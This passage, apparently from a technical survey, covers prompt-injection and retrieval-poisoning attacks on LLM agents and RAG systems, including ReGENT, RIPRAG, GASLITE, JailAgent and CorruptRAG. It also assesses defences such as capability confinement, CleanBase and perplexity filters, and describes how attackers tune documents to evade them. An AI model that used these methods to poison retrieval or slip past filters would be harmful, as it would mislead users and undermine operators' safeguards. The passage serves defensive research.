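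Other studies placed instructions in log fields without deliberately splitting them, unlike Context Stitching, and found much lower rates for some models. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that debug cloud systems and can run repair commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2 per cent of trials. When told not to carry out repairs, most of the models never ran the command, but Llama still did in 30.0 per cent of trials.

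Vulnerability also depends on the task. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), GPT-4o mini was much more vulnerable when summarising logs than when classifying them or recommending a response. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions did not work in those experiments.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that fixed instructions, added to every field the attacker could write, had little effect on the models that sorted its security alerts. They caused a Flash-Lite model to wrongly close one alert and to keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of them, and rated cases with the planted text as more malicious. The study calls fixed strings a weak test, and the difference between adapted and unadapted fragments in *Divide and Inject* supports that judgement. Low success with fixed strings is therefore limited evidence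 of safety against an attacker who can practise.

### Limiting actions after untrusted reading

A filter that looks for malicious text has to connect pieces that may seem harmless alone. *The Devil is in the Context* notes that detection may require linking information across sources and keeping earlier context for later interactions. The number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 tool outputs contain 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A second model could read all 20 outputs together, but it would have to recognise an unstated aim, which the models in Fu and colleagues' study often failed to do. A model that looks specifically for hidden instructions might do better.

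Capability confinement avoids this problem by restricting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text, as the rule against sending did with Trojan Hippo. A monitor separate from the language model could withdraw the tools for sending and deleting mail as soon as Ben's assistant opens an outside message. The model might still join the fragments, but it could not send the confidential report.

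The monitor only needs to know that the assistant has read something untrusted. It does not have to decide which words were dangerous or whether they belonged together. Let $T$ be the set of tools that remain, $R(T)$ all the effects those tools can produce, directly or through one another, and $H$ the effects the operator wants to prevent. The attack cannot cause those effects if

$$R(T) \cap H = \emptyset$$

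that is, if the two sets have nothing in common. The planted text does not appear in this condition, so rewording it, splitting it or repeating it makes no difference. This holds only if the monitor correctly identifies untrusted content and the model cannot change the monitor's rules. If the assistant saves the fragments to memory, the restriction must follow them into later sessions.

Lee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Xiong, Karanjai and colleagues on confining agents according to the capabilities they can reach. It considers attacks that need several observations together to cause a violation. Lee and colleagues leave tests against stronger defences to future work, so the case for confinement here is based on its design rather than on a measured reduction in AdaLCPI's success.

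Calculating $R(T)$ is the difficult part, because a tool's name may not reveal everything it can do. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) listed 143 tools available to one agent and grouped them by effect. Removing the named tools that could contact a person left the agent with no way to do so, but removing the named network tools did not cut off the network, because the agent could still reach it through the shell, a general tool for running commands. Removing named tools left another route open for half of the kinds of effect examined. The exact count is uncertain because the agent classified the tools from their descriptions, but access through the shell is a real danger for any operator who relies on a list of forbidden tools.

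An operator can withhold a tool or check each attempt to use it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) presents these as complementary. Withholding a tool removes the means of attack before the model chooses what to do. Checking each call is more flexible, because a rule can let Ben's assistant email Carla, whom he named in his request, while blocking every other address. That rule must take the address from Ben's request, not from anything the assistant read later.

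The operator may not have to remove every powerful tool. *Unsafe Only in Combination* describes how an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data out can each be useful alone but together allow theft. Cutting off any one of them stops the theft. An assistant that has read outside mail could keep its access to private files if it lost the ability to send, or keep the ability to send if it had not opened any private files. This keeps the files secret but does not stop an agent from deleting them if it has that ability, since deletion does not require sending data out.

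Some attacks also use only permitted actions. If Ben asks the assistant to read a discussion and post a reply in Slack, the posting tool must stay available, and an attacker who wants to damage Ben's reputation may need nothing else. Such attacks succeeded in 54.5 per cent of pairs in Lee and colleagues' main test. Confinement could restrict the reply to one channel, but it would not check the contents, so someone would still have to. A falsehood planted in a summary would get through for the same reason.

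Defences reduce an agent's usefulness most on tasks where it reads untrusted text and then acts on it, such as answering an email or paying an invoice. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), defences that enforce fixed rules can provably block unsafe actions but currently make agents less useful. Das and colleagues measured such a loss when they blocked sending as a defence against Trojan Hippo.

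Asking the user to approve each blocked action recovers some of that loss but interrupts them. If an assistant handles 50 tasks a day, reads outside content in 60 per cent of them and needs to send or delete something in 40 per cent of those, its user gets $50 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 12$ approval requests a day.

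## ReGENT: synonym changes that alter a document's rank

The ReGENT attack replaces a few words in a document with synonyms so that a search ranks the document higher. Song, Liu and colleagues tested it on factual and controversial questions in *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), and it changed the system's answer in 40 to 47 per cent of cases. Divide and Inject hides a command by splitting it into pieces, but a document altered by ReGENT is not split and contains no command, only a false claim or a one-sided argument in ordinary prose.

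### Why synonyms have different embeddings

"Buy a car" and "purchase an automobile" mean the same thing to most readers, but an embedding model gives them similar, not identical, embeddings. The model learns embeddings from the texts in which words appear, and people use these phrases in different contexts. "Purchase" is common in contracts and invoices, while "buy" is common in advertisements and conversation.

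The model adjusts each word's numbers to its context before combining them into one embedding for the passage, so replacing a word can also change what its neighbours contribute. Developers train retrieval models on questions paired with good answers, so the embeddings reflect how people phrase questions. If most drivers ask about "fines", a passage about "penalties" may have an embedding slightly further from those of their questions, even if it is just as useful.

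### From fourth place to third

Suppose a driver asks how long they have to appeal against a parking fine, and the system retrieves three passages. A planted passage with the wrong deadline ranks fourth. The attacker changes a few words, and the passage's cosine similarity to the question rises from 0.78 to 0.81.

| Passage | Similarity before | Rank before | Similarity after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
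| The council's appeal form | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| A motoring club's advice | 0.83 | 2 | 0.83 | 2 |
| The tribunal's list of deadlines | 0.80 | 3 | 0.80 | 4 |
| The planted passage | 0.78 | 4 | 0.81 | 3 |

The planted passage replaces the tribunal's list in the prompt. If that list was the only source of the correct deadline, nothing left in the prompt contradicts the false one.

The edit can change the passage's embedding very little. Raising its cosine similarity to the question from 0.78 to 0.81 reduces the angle between them from 38.7 to 35.9 degrees, so the passage's embedding has to turn by only 2.8 degrees if it turns straight towards the question. The old and new embeddings would then have a cosine similarity of $\cos 2.8^\circ \approx 0.999$.

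A rule that the edited text must stay close to the original may therefore leave the attacker plenty of room. A minimum similarity of 0.97 allows a turn of 14.1 degrees, which could in principle raise the passage's score to

$$\cos(38.7^\circ - 14.1^\circ) \approx 0.91$$

Real edits achieve less because a text has a limited number of replaceable words, and few replacements move the embedding in exactly the right direction.

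### From text classifiers to search results

Word substitution began as a way to fool text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as spam and ordinary mail. In 2018, HotFlip used a classifier's internal gradients to find small changes to a text that altered the classifier's decision. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, credit HotFlip with pioneering gradient-based attacks on text. In 2020, BERT-ATTACK used the language model BERT to attack classifiers built on BERT.

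PRADA applied synonym substitution to search rankings. To succeed, an attack on a ranking must move the altered document above particular competing documents, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to change the category. Song and colleagues added the requirement that the altered document also influence the RAG system's answer.

### What ReGENT searches for

Let $d$ be the original document, $d'$ the edited one, $q$ the question and $y^*$ the answer the attacker wants. ReGENT looks for an edit such that

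$$G\big(q,\,R(q,\,\mathcal{D}\cup\{d'\})\big) = y^* \quad\text{and}\quad \text{sim}(d,d') \ge \tau$$

where $R$ retrieves the top-k from the knowledge base $\mathcal{D}$ with the edited document added, $G$ is the language model, and $\tau$ is the minimum similarity between the two versions. Song and colleagues set $\tau$ at 97 per cent.

The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score for each attempt. The score rises when the document becomes more similar to the question and when the model's answer relies more on the document. It falls when the edited text differs too much from the original.

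Song and colleagues trained a stand-in retriever to imitate the target system's and ran the program against it. They first trained the stand-in on the real system's results for 6,837 questions, then refined it using results for as few as 20. Training took about four hours, and editing one document took between one and 15 minutes.

Song and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the knowledge base and add documents to it, but not change existing ones. The attacker could also see each answer and which documents had reached the top three, but not their scores or order. They call this a black-box setting, but it restricts the attacker less than that term suggests, because the practice copy used the target's own language model. A real attacker would have to identify that model and be able to run it.

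### Success on facts and opinions

The factual test used 100 questions from MS MARCO and its 8.8 million web passages. The second test used 100 controversial topics from the encyclopedia *Britannica*, with about 2,000 documents arguing for or against them. In this test, the attack succeeded if it changed which side the answer took. The main retriever was Co-Condenser, an embedding model trained on MS MARCO.

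| Questions | Answering model | Document reached the top three | Answer changed, once retrieved | Overall ASR | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Llama 3 8B | 65% | 69.2% | 45% | 4.2% |
| Factual | Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 66.6% | 44% | 4.6% |
| Factual | GPT-4o | 64% | 62.5% | 40% | 4.5% |
| Controversial | Llama 3 8B | 79% | 59.4% | 47% | 3.1% |
| Controversial | Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 54.6% | 41% | 3.1% |
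| Controversial | GPT-4o | 74% | 58.1% | 43% | 3.1% |

The overall rate is the product of the two rates before it, for example $0.65 \times 0.692 \approx 0.45$. The documents averaged 110 to 121 words, so the typical edit changed four or five words.

Documents on controversial topics reached the top three more often but changed the answer less often once there. Song and colleagues suggest that such topics offer more documents to promote, while opposing views in the other results keep the answer balanced. The test design may also explain part of the higher retrieval rate. For each controversial topic, the researchers tried up to 20 suitable documents until one entered the top three, so the rate reflects several attempts, and the collection was thousands of times smaller.

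The paper's claim of nearly 50 per cent success against 8.8 million documents is somewhat overstated. The best result on that collection was 45 per cent, and the higher figure of 47 per cent came from the small collection.

### How much the word changes contributed

GPT-4o wrote the documents for the factual test with the false answer already in them, so ReGENT's word changes only had to raise their rank. To isolate the effect of those changes, Song and colleagues kept generating documents for each question until one ranked outside the top three. A real attacker would instead keep any draft that ranked highly without edits.

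A much simpler attack, a short statement of the false answer, did almost as well. It reached the top three for 84 per cent of the factual questions and succeeded for 40 per cent, compared with 65 and 45 per cent for ReGENT. A difference in success of five questions in 100 could easily be due to chance. ReGENT's documents were more persuasive once retrieved, but this may be due more to the fuller text GPT-4o had written than to the synonyms.

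Song and colleagues also tested ReGENT with parts removed. When they optimised only for a higher rank, without considering the model's answer, overall success fell from 45 to 40 per cent on factual questions and from 47 to 44 per cent on controversial ones. Skipping the second stage of the stand-in's training cut success to 21 and 22 per cent, respectively. That stage had raised the share of the retriever's actual top three documents that the stand-in reproduced from 27 to 59 per cent on factual questions and from 48 to 88 per cent on controversial ones. ReGENT therefore works mainly by changing document rankings, and it needs a stand-in that imitates the retriever well.

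### Would a reader notice?

Three people rated documents from successful attacks without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, ReGENT's documents averaged 4.49 for factual questions and 4.22 for controversial ones. Documents containing injected commands scored between 1.17 and 1.81. The raters also found the reasoning in the system's answers natural in at least 90 per cent of ReGENT's cases.

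These scores show that the edited text reads better than a bare command, which is a weak baseline. The published comparison has no score for the unedited originals, so it cannot support the paper's claim that the changes are imperceptible. It also covers only the 17 factual and 49 controversial cases in which all three attacks succeeded.

The automatic check used an embedding model to measure similarity, and the edited documents stayed more than 99 per cent similar to the originals. The parking example shows that a document's rank can change even when the similarity is 0.999. A high score also does not guarantee that a sentence still means the same to a person, especially as ReGENT's replacements could include words from the question that were not strict synonyms.

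Song and colleagues then tested a prompt that warned the answering model, Llama 3 8B, to ignore retrieved text that tried to force or hijack its response. The table gives the ASR with and without this warning.

| Attack | Factual, before | After | Controversial, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGENT | 45% | 42% | 47% | 38% |
| A command to give the chosen answer | 33% | 31% | 61% | 32% |
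| A command that also dismisses the other documents | 42% | 18% | 98% | 27% |

The warning worked best against the most forceful command. It had little effect on ReGENT's factual documents, which contain no command.

### RIPRAG: learning to write the whole document

An attacker who can add documents does not have to preserve any original wording. In *RIPRAG*, Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write complete poisoned documents, using the target system's answers as feedback. They call this the first use of reinforcement learning against RAG systems, although ReGENT had used it the year before.

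The RIPRAG attacker knew nothing about the system's components and could only add documents and ask questions. In the harder tests, at most one of the ten passages the system retrieved was planted. Across three question sets and four answering models, RIPRAG succeeded in 35 to 100 per cent of cases in these tests, compared with 15 to 60 per cent for *PoisonedRAG*'s method of adding the question to a false claim.

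This freedom made the documents easier to spot. One published example concerns whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The document describes the answer it is meant to produce, gives the correct birth years of 1859 and 1933, and then concludes that Lively was born first. The system still gave the wrong answer, but a person reading the document would see the problem at once, so RIPRAG's higher success rates do not mean that it improves on ReGENT's attempt at stealth.

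Training took about one hour on a graphics processor. Querying DeepSeek's model, the only one the researchers accessed through a paid service, cost about $0.70 per instance. The risk of detection is a bigger problem for an attacker than the expense, because each round of feedback requires planting another document and asking another question. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that query limits, or monitoring that detects the repeated attempts, could make the attack impractical.

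### Why some embedding models are easier to fool

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared nine widely used embedding models. Their attack, GASLITE, adds 100 tokens of tuned text after the attacker's message and leaves the message itself unchanged. It uses the embedding model's internals, so it estimates the worst case rather than what an attacker without that access could do by swapping synonyms.

When GASLITE targeted a single known question, its passage ranked first every time on all nine models. The models differed more under simpler attacks. The table covers the five models that use cosine similarity. The second column gives the average similarity between a question and an unrelated passage, and the third shows how often that passage reached the top ten after the attacker added the question to it.

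| Model | Similarity of unrelated text | Top ten with the question added |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 59% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 90% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 33% |
| MPNet | 0.00 | 33% |

E5's embeddings occupy a narrow part of the available space, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts look fairly similar. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that this helps an attacker because one planted passage can lie close to many questions. In their tests on whole topics, such as all questions about Harry Potter, E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across a handful of models, and Arctic's result in the table does not fit it.

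A minimum similarity for retrieval chosen for one model can also be useless in another, because their scales differ. A score of 0.78 is only a little above the level of unrelated text in E5 but would indicate a very close match in MiniLM.

The other four models rank by the dot product alone, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found them more vulnerable overall. Under this measure, a text can rank first because its embedding is long, as the canteen passage did in the first worked example, and GASLITE exploited this. With Contriever, a single planted passage reached the top ten for every test question on a topic. Many studies of poisoning use Contriever, so their success rates may overstate the risk to systems built on other models. Scaling all embeddings to the same length removes the advantage of long ones, but an attacker can still write a passage to target a particular question.

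Competition from genuine passages gave less protection against GASLITE than earlier results might suggest. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added ten plain advertisements for it to a collection of more than eight million passages, including about 115,000 that mentioned the iPhone or its maker. None of the advertisements ranked in the top ten for any test question. After Ben-Tov and Sharif tuned them on E5, at least one reached the top ten for 76 per cent of the questions.

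Switching to another embedding model does not reliably defeat text tuned for the old one. *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its poisoned documents kept some of their effect on other retrievers, including one from OpenAI. The attack is easier to spot because its poisoned documents make up as much as 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base, or 5,000 documents in a store of a million.

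### Poisoning the model that does the ranking

An attacker can also alter the ranking model rather than the documents. Many systems use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the first results. An attacker who controls the reranker's training examples can give it a lasting bias toward certain words or claims. The attack in *Humpty Dumpty* altered an embedding model in a similar way.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Fixating on Prompts*, trained a reranker in this way as part of JailAgent, an attack on AI agents. They paired each poisoned response with a harmless one and rewarded the reranker for scoring the poisoned one higher. They built the poisoned responses around the words in the user's request that most influenced the agent's output. The reranker chose among answers drafted by a language model, so the study does not measure the effect on retrieved documents.

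With GPT-5 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, human reviewers judged 65.8 per cent of the attacks successful, compared with 54.6 per cent for AgentPoison, an earlier attack that plants triggers in a knowledge base. The agent's exam score fell only from 72.3 per cent without an attack to 71.9 per cent with one, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would have had no warning.

JailAgent also planted entries in the agent's memory, and its main results combine the effects of those entries and the reranker. A separate test gives some idea of how much the reranker contributed. When Mao and colleagues removed 80 per cent of the reranker's poisoned training data, the attack's success rate with GPT-4o on a set of reasoning questions fell from 62.9 to 48.0 per cent.

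As with model collapse, deleting documents would not undo the damage, because it is in the model's weights. But the attacker needs far more access than they would to plant a poisoned document, since few people can train or replace a company's ranking model.

### Rewording the question

ReGENT's edits target a particular wording of the question. If the system rephrases the question before searching, every similarity score changes, and an edited document that was 0.01 ahead of the next passage may fall in rank. It may also rise, because the scores of the genuine passages change too.

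Xi and colleagues tested three defences against RIPRAG: rewording, HyDE and RAGuard. With HyDE, a language model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system searches for passages similar to that draft. RAGuard targets poisoned documents directly. In these tests, the system retrieved ten passages, and the attacker planted one.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
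| None | 62% | 86% | 58% |
| Reworded question | 51% | 78% | 42% |
| HyDE | 60% | 78% | 33% |
| RAGuard | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| RAGuard, against an attack model with twice the trainable parameters | 28% | 23% | 26% |

Rewording reduced the attack's success by 8 to 16 percentage points, roughly in line with the small effect Chang and colleagues found on tuned strings. RIPRAG's documents stay close to the subject however the user phrases the question. A document that relies on a few synonyms and only narrowly outranks others could be more sensitive to rewording, but these experiments did not test that.

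Rewording and HyDE each add a call to a language model before every search. Xi and colleagues give no figures for the resulting delay or for the effect on harmless questions, so an operator cannot tell from this study whether a reduction of 8 to 16 points justifies using either method.

### Reranking the results

A reranker usually reads the question and a passage together, which lets it judge relevance more precisely than a comparison of two separate embeddings. But relevance is the wrong test for this attack, because a fluent passage that gives the wrong appeal deadline is highly relevant to a question about deadlines.

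Song and colleagues tested ReGENT on 50 questions with two stronger pipelines. One used BM25 followed by reranking with Co-Condenser. The other combined BM25 and Co-Condenser in hybrid retrieval, which had blocked the original Semantic Chameleon pairs. ReGENT's ASR stayed above 40 per cent against both. With only 50 questions, an observed rate of 40 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 28 to 54 per cent, so the test cannot rule out a modest benefit from the stronger pipelines. The extra stages may have given so little protection because ReGENT's stand-in imitates the final results, regardless of how they were produced.

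RIPRAG's results are similarly mixed. Xi and colleagues compared a single embedding model with a pipeline that fused several rankings, using a reranker in both cases. With one planted document, the more complex pipeline lowered the attack's success in six of the 12 combinations of question set and model and raised it in the other six.

### Training models to ignore small changes

Robust training would make an embedding model less sensitive to synonyms, for instance by training it to give an edited passage nearly the same score as the original. Suppose no permitted edit could raise a score by more than $\varepsilon$. A document with score $s$ could then enter the top-k only if

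$$s + \varepsilon > s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score of the lowest-ranked passage in the top-k. In the parking example, $s = 0.78$ and $s_k = 0.80$, so a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would keep the planted passage out. It would not stop a passage that started at 0.795, or one that the attacker wrote from scratch to score well.

Too little sensitivity to synonym changes would also harm ordinary searches. For example, "fine" and "penalty" are interchangeable in a question about parking but not in one about football. Ben-Tov and Sharif propose training models to spread their embeddings more evenly, but leave it to future work to test whether this would make the models harder to attack. None of these studies measured the benefits or drawbacks of robust training.

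### Giving the attacker less feedback

Both ReGENT and RIPRAG require the attacker to observe the target, so query limits could hinder them, though such limits did nothing against Morris II. At 100 questions a day, collecting results for the 6,837 questions in ReGENT's first training stage would take about 68 days. An attacker who already had a good general retriever could skip most of that work, since the second stage needed only about 20 examples.

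Hiding the retrieved documents would remove the signal that ReGENT's stand-in learns from. It would also stop users from checking an answer's sources, which is often how they discover that a passage is wrong.

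## CleanBase and other similarity filters: what rewording can hide

A similarity filter removes or flags passages that are suspiciously similar to the user's question, to known malicious text or to one another. Operators can also check a passage's fluency by measuring its perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts its words. All four checks depend on wording, so edits like those that raise a document's rank in ReGENT can also get a planted passage past a filter. But an edit that helps a passage pass one check can make another more likely to flag it.

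### Passages that repeat the question

Many planted texts closely repeat the question to rank higher, and a filter can remove retrieved passages that do this. The filter has to check for repeated wording rather than a high embedding score, because a good answer also scores highly.

*CamoDocs* tested a filter that removed a passage if any stretch of it closely matched the question's words. Against this filter, PoisonedRAG succeeded in 9 per cent of cases with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, compared with 52 to 64 per cent under five other defences.

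Paraphrasing the question hides it from a word-by-word comparison, but a language model can still detect it. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, did the check, attacks with a paraphrased question succeeded in only 6 to 8 per cent of cases, while an attack that left the question out succeeded in 73 per cent.

In these tests, the word-matching filter had little effect on how often ordinary questions were answered correctly. It might do more harm on a help site whose pages use customers' questions as headings. In Sung and colleagues' tests, a similar rule halved ranking quality for NFCorpus's short queries.

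### Text that resembles known attacks

A filter can also compare each document with malicious text from earlier attacks, often using a classifier trained on examples. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors of injected instructions, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, on six document collections.

PromptGuard caught almost every document that contained an explicit command but also flagged an average of 27.9 per cent of legitimate documents. DataSentinel flagged only 0.4 per cent of legitimate documents but missed between 19 and 70 per cent of those with commands. On the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, whose documents contain a false claim but no command, PromptGuard missed 35.6 per cent and DataSentinel missed 98.4 per cent.

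Rewording can remove the phrases that a detector associates with commands. A false claim may not contain any such phrases. For example, "the museum opened in 1931" looks the same whether it is an error, a lie or the truth.

### How CleanBase finds groups

CleanBase, the filter that Jin and colleagues introduced in May 2026, compares the stored documents with one another. An attacker who plants five passages for one question usually makes them all resemble the question and support the same answer, so their embeddings lie unusually close together. CleanBase looks for such groups before the system answers any questions:

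1. It links each document to the ten others with the most similar embeddings.
2. It keeps only the links whose similarity is exceptionally high.
3. It flags every document in a clique, which is a group of at least three documents that are all linked to one another.

To set the threshold for the second step, CleanBase takes a random half of the links and calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their similarities. It then keeps the links above

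$$\tau = \mu + 2.5\,\sigma$$

For example, if the mean were 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.08, the threshold would be 0.90. This step is essential. When the researchers left it out on two collections, CleanBase flagged more than 99 per cent of the honest documents.

To run CleanBase, the operator needs only the stored documents and an embedding model. The operator does not have to know which questions the attacker is targeting or which phrases to look for.

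### What CleanBase caught and missed

The six collections ranged from 5,183 scientific documents to 5.4 million Wikipedia passages. Jin and colleagues tested nine attacks, five of which used explicit commands. Phantom, one of the other four, responds to particular trigger words in a question. The table gives averages across the collections, except for the column on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Malicious documents missed | Missed on Natural Questions | ASR without a filter | ASR after cleaning |
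|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of explicit command | 0–2% | 0–4.6% | 75–85% | 5–8% |
| GASLITE | 0% | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 5.7% | 9.6% | 52.7% | 8.3% |
| Phantom | 16.5% | 19.9% | 40.2% | 11.5% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 34.2% | 72.6% | 58.3% | 29.5% |

An attack success rate (ASR) of about 5 per cent is probably close to the minimum for most of these attacks, because the model sometimes gave the attacker's answer even when no malicious document had reached the prompt.

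White-box PoisonedRAG tunes each document separately against the retriever, which makes the documents less alike. On Natural Questions, CleanBase reduced its attack success rate only from 91 to 73 per cent. CleanBase therefore did much better against attacks that produced near-copies than against this one, which varied its documents without trying to evade the filter.

CleanBase's detection rate also depends heavily on the embedding model. Against black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, it missed 9.6 per cent of malicious documents with a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, 41.6 per cent with the original Contriever and 92.6 per cent with ANCE, another retrieval model. An operator can't assume that published detection rates will hold for a different model.

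### The cost of false alarms

CleanBase wrongly flagged 1.9 per cent of benign documents on average. On Natural Questions, it wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent, or about 48,000 documents. If an attacker plants five documents for each of 100 questions, CleanBase catches about 452 of the 500. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged documents is then malicious, and having people review all of them would be impractical.

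Jin and colleagues argue that these removals do little damage because other documents contain the same information. The system found at least one correct source for 66.0 per cent of ordinary questions before cleaning and 65.7 per cent after.

The researchers also had a language model write questions about documents that a filter had wrongly flagged. Cleaning reduced the accuracy score on these questions only from 83.4 to 82.8 per cent. But the researchers sampled the documents from the combined false alarms of CleanBase, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, and PromptGuard had flagged about 15 times as many honest documents as CleanBase on average. Most of the questions were therefore probably about documents that CleanBase had kept, so the test likely understates the harm to questions that depend on a removed document.

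Some document stores also have less redundancy than Wikipedia. A company may have only one document on an unusual contract. Near-copies can be legitimate, such as three versions of a policy with different dates, and automatic removal could delete the current version along with the old ones.

Cleaning in advance adds no delay when someone asks a question. On FiQA, a collection of 57,638 financial documents, CleanBase took one minute, PromptGuard took 13 minutes and DataSentinel took more than ten hours. The operator would still have to compare each new document with the whole store as it arrives, because an attacker could plant five related passages over several weeks.

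### Attackers who know about CleanBase

Jin and colleagues adapted both versions of PoisonedRAG to evade the filter. In the black-box test, a language model reworded the planted documents to make them as different as possible while keeping their meaning. In the white-box test, the attacker knew every detail of the filter and the RAG system and tuned the documents to stay close to the question but far from one another. The table gives averages over the six collections.

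| | Reworded, black-box | Tuned, white-box |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack's ASR, no filter | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| Adapted attack's ASR, no filter | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Adapted documents missed by CleanBase | 20.3% | 96.1% |
| Adapted attack's ASR with CleanBase | 20.0% | 37.3% |

CleanBase missed about 20 per cent of documents after ordinary rewording, up from about 6 per cent, but it still more than halved the attack's success rate. The results varied by collection. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 41.4 per cent of the reworded documents, and the attack succeeded 52 per cent of the time.

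Jin and colleagues describe CleanBase as robust because evading it makes an attack less effective. This is fair for the black-box test. In the white-box test, making the documents differ lowered the attack success rate by about ten percentage points, but CleanBase then lowered it by only another 1.4 points. Few attackers would know as much as this one did, though if a system uses a public embedding model, they already have a good part of that knowledge.

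The researchers also derived upper limits on CleanBase's error rates. The limit on missed documents depends on how similar the malicious documents are to one another, which the attacker controls, so these limits do not guarantee security.

An attacker can also plant only one or two documents per question, which leaves no malicious clique to find. On FiQA, reducing the number from five to two lowered black-box PoisonedRAG's attack success rate from 42 to 29 per cent, and CleanBase did not reduce it further.

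### CorruptRAG leaves no group to find

Other attacks need only one document per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called CorruptRAG. Its document presents the correct answer as out of date, so it can change the model's answer even when accurate passages outnumber it.

CorruptRAG succeeded in 84 to 98 per cent of cases across three question sets and four OpenAI models, compared with 52 to 83 per cent for black-box PoisonedRAG limited to one document. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference to CorruptRAG. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the evidence for the correct answer on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69 to 14 per cent, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97 to 80 per cent.

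Jin and colleagues did not test CleanBase on CorruptRAG, but CleanBase would probably miss the attack, because a clique needs at least three documents and CorruptRAG adds only one. CleanBase could flag that document only if it happened to be very similar to at least two others that were also similar to each other.

A language model asked to detect attacks did no better. On Natural Questions, it flagged 10 per cent of the malicious documents from the attack's main version and 20 per cent of honest documents. The same method flagged 95 per cent of documents with explicit commands.

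CorruptRAG is vulnerable to the simpler check for repeated questions because its document includes the target question. In the *CamoDocs* tests, that check reduced its success rate to between 2 and 10 per cent. Planting ten copies per question instead of one produced tighter clusters, and CorruptRAG's success rate against TrustRAG's clustering filter fell from 30.0 to 8.3 per cent.

### How different two relevant documents can be

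A group filter relies on the idea that two documents close to the same question are also close to each other. Cosine similarity guarantees this only when both documents are extremely close to the question.

Suppose the angle between the question and each of two documents is $\theta$, so that each has similarity $s = \cos\theta$ to the question. The documents are furthest apart when they lie on opposite sides of the question, with an angle of $2\theta$ between them. For $s \ge 0$, their similarity to each other can therefore be as low as

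$$\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1 = 2s^2 - 1$$

As an example with only two numbers per embedding, let the question be $(1, 0)$ and the documents $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. All three have length 1, so their dot products are also their cosine similarities. Each document has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, but their similarity to each other is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times (-0.6) = 0.28$$

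At $s = 0.95$, the limit is much higher, at $2 \times 0.95^2 - 1 = 0.805$.

A filter with a threshold of 0.90 would be certain to link two such documents only if $2s^2 - 1 \ge 0.90$, which requires $s$ to be at least about 0.975. An attacker's documents may not need to be that close to the question. In Chang and colleagues' tests on MS MARCO, the score a planted passage had to beat averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. Two documents that each score 0.82 against the question could in principle have a similarity to each other of only 0.34.

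More documents leave less room to spread out. For $m$ documents that each have similarity $s$ to the question, the average similarity over all pairs cannot be lower than

$$s^2 - \frac{1-s^2}{m-1}$$

With $s = 0.80$, this gives 0.28 for two documents, 0.46 for three and 0.55 for five, all far below a threshold of 0.90.

The similarity between real texts may be well above these limits. Two passages that answer the same question share a subject and often many words, and two passages that support the same false answer share even more. Some embedding models also give fairly high scores to unrelated text. The bound shows that closeness to a question does not guarantee that planted documents will resemble one another, but it does not show that an attacker can easily write documents that differ that much.

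*CamoDocs* illustrates the gap between the bound and practice. Documents tuned to spread apart still had an average similarity of about 0.84 to one another. But an attacker only has to get below a filter's threshold, which is 0.88 by default in TrustRAG. Documents with random word changes averaged about 0.90 and succeeded against TrustRAG 16.3 per cent of the time, while the tuned documents succeeded 29.1 per cent of the time. The threshold lies between the two averages, which may help explain why such a small difference mattered.

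The bound also assumes that the filter and the retriever use the same embedding model. If they use different models, there is no fixed limit on how far apart the documents can be in the filter's embeddings, even when they are all close to the question in the retriever's.

### Perplexity and fluent attacks

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts each word of a text from the words before it. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

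$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})\right)$$

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of one in 30, the text's perplexity is 30. Strings of unrelated words score much higher, so a filter can catch them by rejecting anything above a threshold. An attacker can respond by choosing words that read naturally, and can check the perplexity with a public language model before planting the document.

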